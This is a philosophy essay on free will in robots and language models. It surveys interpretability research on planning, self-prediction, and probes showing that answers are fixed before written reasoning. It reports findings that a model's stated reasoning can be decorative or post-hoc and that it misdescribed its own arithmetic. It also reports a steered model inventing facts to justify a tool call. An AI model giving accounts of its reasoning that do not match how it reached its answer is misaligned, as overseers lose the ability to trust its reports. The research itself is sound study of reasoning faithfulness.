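Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, questions whether language models are agents at all. She suggests that an agent is something that things can be "up to", which is close to Maier's idea of settling. Anyone who adopts this definition has to decide whether anything is up to the machine before calling it an agent. List instead infers from the machine's agency that it has options.

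### What robots might lack

According to List, Keith Farnsworth argued in 2017 that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes". The term comes from Kant's account of organisms as wholes whose parts exist for and by means of one another. The heart and lungs keep each other alive, whereas a robot's wheels don't maintain its battery, and a factory made both.

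An animal looks for food to keep itself alive, but a delivery robot carries parcels because the building's managers want them delivered. This difference could explain why a robot's goals don't seem to be its own. It is less clear why a choice must serve the chooser's own survival to be free. A nurse may choose to work a night shift for her patients' benefit, and her choice would be no less free if her body had been made in a factory.

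Sven Nyholm makes the related point that people initiate and supervise what machines do, so we should speak of humans and robots collaborating, not of machines acting on their own. List replies that a system that acts only when prompted can still choose while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is an agent in summer. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody foresaw.

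In a 2004 paper that List discusses, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders accept that machines can be agents, even moral agents, but don't think this requires free will. They reserve free will for beings with special internal states that perhaps only humans have. But they also say that artificial agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they are interactive and adaptive. List therefore thinks he and they disagree mainly about how to define free will. This may understate the disagreement, since someone who thinks free will requires such internal states won't accept a definition that omits them.

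Maier argues that consciousness, an obvious candidate for what is missing, is a separate matter from choice. A puppet that could feel pain would be conscious without choosing anything, and a philosophical zombie, which lacks consciousness, might still face options and choose among them. List agrees, because his conditions concern what an observer can explain, not what it is like to be the system. The puppet example is convincing, but the zombie example will convince only readers who already think that choosing requires no experience.

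### Adding a random step

Some writers look for free will in unpredictability. List cites Hadley's *The Free Will Algorithm* (2025) in this discussion. Sanchis's *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018) gives a detailed design in which an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random.

In Sanchis's example, an agent has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is nice. After it picks one, a switch may turn on a random choice among driving, cycling, walking and staying put. The agent may know little or nothing about what triggers the switch. Sanchis thinks that without the random part the agent would be like accounting software, and that without the predictable part it would behave erratically.

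Suppose the switch operates on one sunny day in ten, and each of the four options is then equally likely. On a sunny day the agent walks with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925, and takes each of the other three options with probability 0.025. According to Sanchis, the agent expresses its free will only when the whole process takes place, including the random step. So it does not express free will when it walks because the sun is shining, but it does when it drives for no reason it knows of, which seems backwards. A programmer could also add such a switch to the delivery robot in a few lines of code, and the robot would then have less control over its route.

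Christian List replies that a predictable choice can still be free. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. His reply applies equally well to machines and people.

Libertarians need not accept Sanchis's design either. They want undetermined choices that a person makes for her own reasons, and the switch doesn't provide these. Free will sceptics think people lack free will too, so they don't see its absence in a machine as special to machines. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, so both groups are in the minority.

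### What people say about machines

Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked 25 people in Spain about a man called John in an autonomous car. In one version, John wasn't touching the steering wheel, and participants answered yes or no to whether the car acted freely. In the other, he was touching it, and they answered whether John acted freely. They attributed freedom to John more than to the car (p < 0.002). Answers from 25 volunteers about one car are too little evidence for Astobiza's conclusion that the general public doesn't attribute free will to artificial systems.

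Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, provide better evidence. They recruited participants online and described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a person. One group read that its inner workings were deterministic, and another that they were indeterministic. A third group read that scientists could predict and steer its behaviour, and a fourth that they couldn't. The analysis covered the 300 people who passed a comprehension question. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the table gives the mean ratings.

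| Statement about the machines | Deterministic (84 people) | Indeterministic (68) | Controllable (70) | Uncontrollable (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
| They deliberate and make choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
| Their wants and beliefs explain what they do | 2.54 | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| They are morally responsible | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

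Even the uncontrollable machine scored slightly below the midpoint of 4 for free will. Determinism lowered all four ratings. Controllability lowered the ratings for free will and choice, but did not significantly change the other two. So people seem to connect free will with unpredictability, as Sanchis does, but they don't seem to think that unpredictability makes a machine more responsible.

The third row suggests that some participants misunderstood determinism. A deterministic machine's wants and beliefs can explain its behaviour just as well as an indeterministic machine's. Participants may have thought that "deterministic" meant the machine's own reasoning made no difference, the same confusion that makes the argument from fixed code persuasive. Björnsson and Shepherd didn't ask about a deterministic human in this study, so we can't tell whether people are stricter with machines. Their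 participants also answered before ChatGPT existed.

Participants in a 2024 study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, were fairly willing to hold AI responsible. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 3.52 when asked how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share, but only 2.28 when asked how likely it is that a computer could ever become conscious. The questions were not about free will, and some participants who held AI responsible may have meant only that somebody should answer for the system's mistakes.

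### Free will without responsibility

Suppose the delivery robot runs over someone's foot because the quickest route goes through a crowd. Even if the robot has free will in List's sense, it would be strange to blame it. It compares routes by travel time, and nothing in its program represents injury, so it can't count injury as a reason to go another way.

List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. He thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. Maier also treats free will and moral responsibility as separate questions. Floridi and Sanders separate them differently, by allowing a machine to be a moral agent without free will. Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) examines the two together in language models, and emphasises responsiveness to reasons and alignment with values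 as conditions of responsibility.

Engineers could make the robot treat each risk of injury as a ten-minute delay. It would then avoid crowds, but it would weigh an injury in the same way as a slow lift. Moral thought presumably requires more than this, such as the ability to recognise that hurting someone is wrong even when it causes no delay. How much more is disputed, and List's three conditions do not settle the question.

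A machine that could think morally might still not deserve blame. Pereboom would say that it doesn't, any more than the woman who kept the wallet does, if causes beyond its control determined what it did. Engineers also deliberately give a machine its goals, which makes it more like Betty in the case where neuroscientists programmed her at the start of her life than like someone with a normal upbringing. So a person who thinks that deliberate programming is an excuse but determinism alone isn't can blame the woman and excuse the machine.

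In either case, the engineers would remain responsible for how they built the machine. We might still hold the machine answerable in the weaker sense that Pereboom accepts, by asking for its reasons so that it acts better next time. Asking the robot would be pointless, because it can't answer and the engineers can simply change its code. Asking would make sense only with a machine that could consider the criticism and change its behavior in response.

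## Do language models weigh options that are still open to them?

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question from memory or search the web first. Before doing either, it writes three paragraphs that mention both options and conclude in favour of searching. This resembles deliberation, but the language model learned from text that people wrote, so it might write like someone making a decision even if the writing had no effect on what it did next.

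The openness and efficacy conditions concern what a deliberator believes, which is hard to establish for a language model. But they suggest three questions that researchers can test:

- Does the system represent more than one action?
- Is the outcome unsettled for the system while it reasons?
- Does its reasoning determine what it does, so that a different conclusion would have led to a different action?

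For the delivery robot, the answer to all three questions is yes, and its engineers know this because they wrote the program. The calculations inside a language model come from training, not from a programmer, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what those calculations do.

### What random sampling adds

A language model reads the text so far and calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A simple procedure then picks one, adds it to the text, and the model starts again. The procedure may always take the most likely token, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities.

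Suppose the model gives "search" a probability of 0.8 and "answer" a probability of 0.2. With random draws, the chatbot will search on some runs and answer from memory on others. We can't answer any of the three questions from this variation. The 0.2 doesn't show that the model represented what answering from memory would lead to. The draw comes after the model has calculated the probabilities, so the result is uncertain in the way the atom's decay was for the robot with a detector, not because the model is still comparing options. The draw, rather than the model's reasoning, then settles which option the chatbot takes.

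Conversely, a model that always takes the most likely token could still hold several candidates and compare them.

Chance can matter more in a long piece of reasoning, because the model reads back what it has written. As a result of a random draw, the model might write that the question concerns this week's news, and this may lead it to search. Chance then affects which reasons come up, but this leaves open whether those reasons determine the action.

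### Candidate words for the end of a line

The best-known evidence that a language model represents alternatives comes from rhymes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote a second line that compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

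Instead, they found internal signals for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then changed these signals to see what would happen:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the wording in the middle of the line changed to lead up to "habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added a signal for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
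- When they added a signal for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.

So the model had at least two endings available, and the one it was heading for influenced the words before it. This is good evidence that it represented more than one option, but weaker evidence that it *weighed* them, because the experiments don't show it comparing how the two lines would read.

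The method is also limited because it traces signals in a simplified copy of the model, though the researchers tested the effects in the original. They say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. The copy may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

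Later studies tried simpler methods on more models. *What's the plan?* (2026) covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It tests rhymes and also questions with answers such as "elephant", where a model that has planned the noun should write "an" before it. Across these models, adding a signal in advance could change the rhyme or answer and the words leading up to it.

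Ma and Rui (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Where's the Plan?* after testing more than ten model sizes across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break in all three families, especially in the larger models. But when they swapped that state for one from another text, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

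The two studies may be compatible, because adding a strong signal shows that a model *can* use information at the line break, while swapping the model's own signal shows whether it normally does. The other models may look back at the first line only when they reach the rhyming word.

### Can a model say what it will do?

If a model already treated it as settled that it would search, answering from memory would no longer be open to it. One way to look for signs that a model has settled on an action is to ask it what it will do. A correct prediction isn't enough, since an outsider who had studied the model might predict its action equally well. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, information that a model has about itself and an equally well-informed outsider lacks.

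In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict features of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on the same facts to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, and Binder and colleagues concluded that it had privileged access to its own behaviour.

Other researchers have offered a less exciting explanation. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but attributes this to their having the same learned abstractions available. It doesn't follow that they observe their own processing. *Looking Inward* also has more direct challengers:

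- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each on facts about itself and on facts about the other. Training improved the predictions a good deal, but the outsider did as well as the model itself.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say they would do with what they do in nine tests, such as whether they give in to pushback. The correlation was only 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general".
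- *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asks models to predict which considerations their own forecasts will turn on. Models were significantly better at this for their own forecasts than for another model's in only two of six comparisons.

On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in every model family tested, a model's own explanations of its behaviour help to predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But the other models came from different families, so resemblance could also explain this result.

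The evidence for privileged access is therefore weak, though the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it mixed. We would expect poor self-prediction if the outcome were still unsettled for the model, but also if it were settled somewhere in the model that its answers about itself don't draw on. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own arithmetic didn't match how it did the sum. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, but when asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

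A model's success at predicting its own choice would also be ambiguous, because the model might predict the choice by making it early. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that models performed at about chance on a test of self-modelling when they answered immediately, but several recent models reached human level when they could write out their thinking first. Those models may have worked out their answers as they wrote rather than retrieved them.

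*Strangers to Themselves* reports that training a model on the record of its own behaviour taught it some narrow self-predictions, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. Ismael's account of interference would lead us to expect this change.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) proposes a test closer to the question about deliberation. A model reads an ethical dilemma and gives its immediate probabilities for two actions. In a separate prompt, it predicts what probabilities it would give after reasoning step by step. This prediction is close to an act credence because it is about how the model's own thinking will end.

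### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text, instead of relying on the model's output. They fit a simple formula, called a probe, to these numbers to predict something, such as whether the final answer will be yes or no.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families just before the models began their written reasoning. The score in the table is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much written reasoning helped the largest of the five models.

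| Task | Probe score, lowest to highest of five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87.4%, 87.8% |
| Judge whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 | 89.8%, 88.6% |
| Judge whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | 77.8%, 89.0% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65.4%, 89.6% |

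The final answer was easiest to read in advance on the tasks where reasoning made little difference. On the logic task, the models seem to have worked out much of the answer while writing.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models that had such training, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general knowledge questions, probes could often identify the final answer almost immediately, long before another model could identify it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

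The same thing happens with actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a software tool or reply without one. Probes predicting this choice before the first word of reasoning scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks.

### Is an early answer a settled one?

A successful probe does not show that these models decide first and reason afterwards. Before the delivery robot compares its two estimates, an engineer could fit a probe that subtracts the estimate for corridor A from the one for B and predicts A whenever the result is positive. The probe would be right every time, but the robot would not yet have chosen, because the probe does a subtraction that the robot's program has not yet done.

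Similarly, a probe may detect facts about the question that will lead the model to its answer, such as the lack of an available tool that can play a song. Cox and colleagues think their probes found general concepts like "implausible" rather than a stored answer.

Stopping a model early gives better evidence because the model then has to produce the answer itself. When Boppana and colleagues interrupted the reasoning on knowledge questions and required an answer, the model often gave its final choice after only a short stretch of reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was also at least 90% from start to finish. In many of these cases, the answer was probably fixed before the model wrote out its deliberation.

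Even then, the model may have compared options before it started writing. It does many calculations while it reads the question, and the chess network that Cruz studied can look several moves ahead without writing anything. An answer that is ready before the first written word could be the result of deliberation that has already finished, so we shouldn't assume that the written reasoning is the whole process.

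An early answer can also change. The probe first predicted one answer from DeepSeek-R1 to a question about Python, then switched to another at about the time the model's written reasoning reached a difference between two versions of the language. In the tool experiments, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases, but differed in the rest. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on anachronisms with a misleading version, each of the five models changed its answer in more than half of the cases, even though this was one of the tasks where the original answer was easiest to predict in advance. A model can lean strongly towards one option while the other is still open, like the diner who is 95% likely to order fish.

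*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) measures how the range of likely outcomes narrows as a model reasons. The researchers stop the reasoning after each step, let the model finish it many times by random sampling, and count how often each behaviour follows. Reasoning models often start with several likely outcomes and settle on one along the way. This method shows which steps matter, but it measures how likely each outcome is, not whether it is still open from the model's point of view. If the model always took the most likely token, every continuation would be the same from the beginning, even before the model had compared any options.

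### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by altering that reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the false step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On one of those harder tasks, multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led it to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

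Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trend. A small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 followed errors less often.

Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. But it could also get the right answer by noticing and correcting an error inserted into that reasoning, as a careful person would if someone changed a 2 to a 7 in her notes. Its reasoning would then still produce the answer. The two explanations proved hard to tell apart. When Jia and Mu used another language model to classify the cases where Gemma recovered, the share classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on that model's instructions.

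Cases where a model does follow an error can also be misleading. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that models in such experiments often copy an answer from the altered text, even when it conflicts with their own calculation. A model that writes "B" because the previous sentence said "the answer is B" isn't acting on a reason for B. The results with altered numbers are more convincing, as long as the change doesn't state the answer.

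*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests a model's reasoning one step at a time. The researchers slightly change the numbers in one step, ask the model for an immediate answer and check whether it still matches the original. They call a step "decorative" if it has almost no effect on the answer. A single piece of reasoning can therefore mix decorative steps with steps that determine the answer.

### Changing the choice from inside

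Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the model's activations without changing the text. They calculated the average difference in activations between cases where the model went on to call a tool and cases where it didn't, then added or subtracted this difference while the model ran. The table shows how many of 100 choices changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and set of tasks | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
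|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A signal taken from an unrelated task changed none, so the effect wasn't just general damage. But the result doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because changing one of the robot's estimates can also change its route by changing what the robot compares.

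In one case, the user asked for a song, and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B originally explained that it couldn't play the song, but with the added signal, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two judging models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's induced tool calls on When2Call, and 53 of those involved invented facts or intentions.

These cases resemble the harder version of Betty's case, in which the neuroscientists change her judgement as well as her choice. The written reasoning still leads to the action, but something else has selected the reasoning. Cox and colleagues, who steered answers in a similar way, also found cases closer to Betty's original one, in which the model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. In those cases its written judgement made no difference to what it did, which is what the efficacy condition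 is meant to exclude. However, they were also steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly.

Neither experiment shows how often this happens without interference. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. On When2Call, the strongest signal induced 62 tool calls with written reasoning and 29 without. The signal may have worked partly through the reasoning, though a longer text also gives it more chances to affect the output.

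### Newer models and harder choices

The experiments on internal states cover only Claude 3.5 Haiku and models that anyone can download, the largest of which is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run the same experiments on the leading companies' newest systems unless the companies give them access. Results vary even among reasoning models, since Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one they tried.

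Asking a model to predict its own behavior doesn't require such access, so *Strangers to Themselves* includes leading models. It finds that greater scale brings no detectable gain in knowledge specific to the model itself.

Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to reveal their answers to the same knowledge questions earlier. A guess based on this one family is that the newest systems might settle more questions before they write anything, but still need written reasoning for harder ones.

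Most of the tasks also have a right answer, which makes it hard to tell a choice from a calculation. A better test would have the model choose between two acceptable actions, such as recommending one of two charities. Researchers could ask the model beforehand what it will recommend, stop it at several points to see what it would say, and then change one of the reasons, for example by halving what the first charity achieves with each donation. If the model had represented both charities, had not yet settled on one and then moved towards the second because of that change, the answer to all three questions would be yes for that choice.
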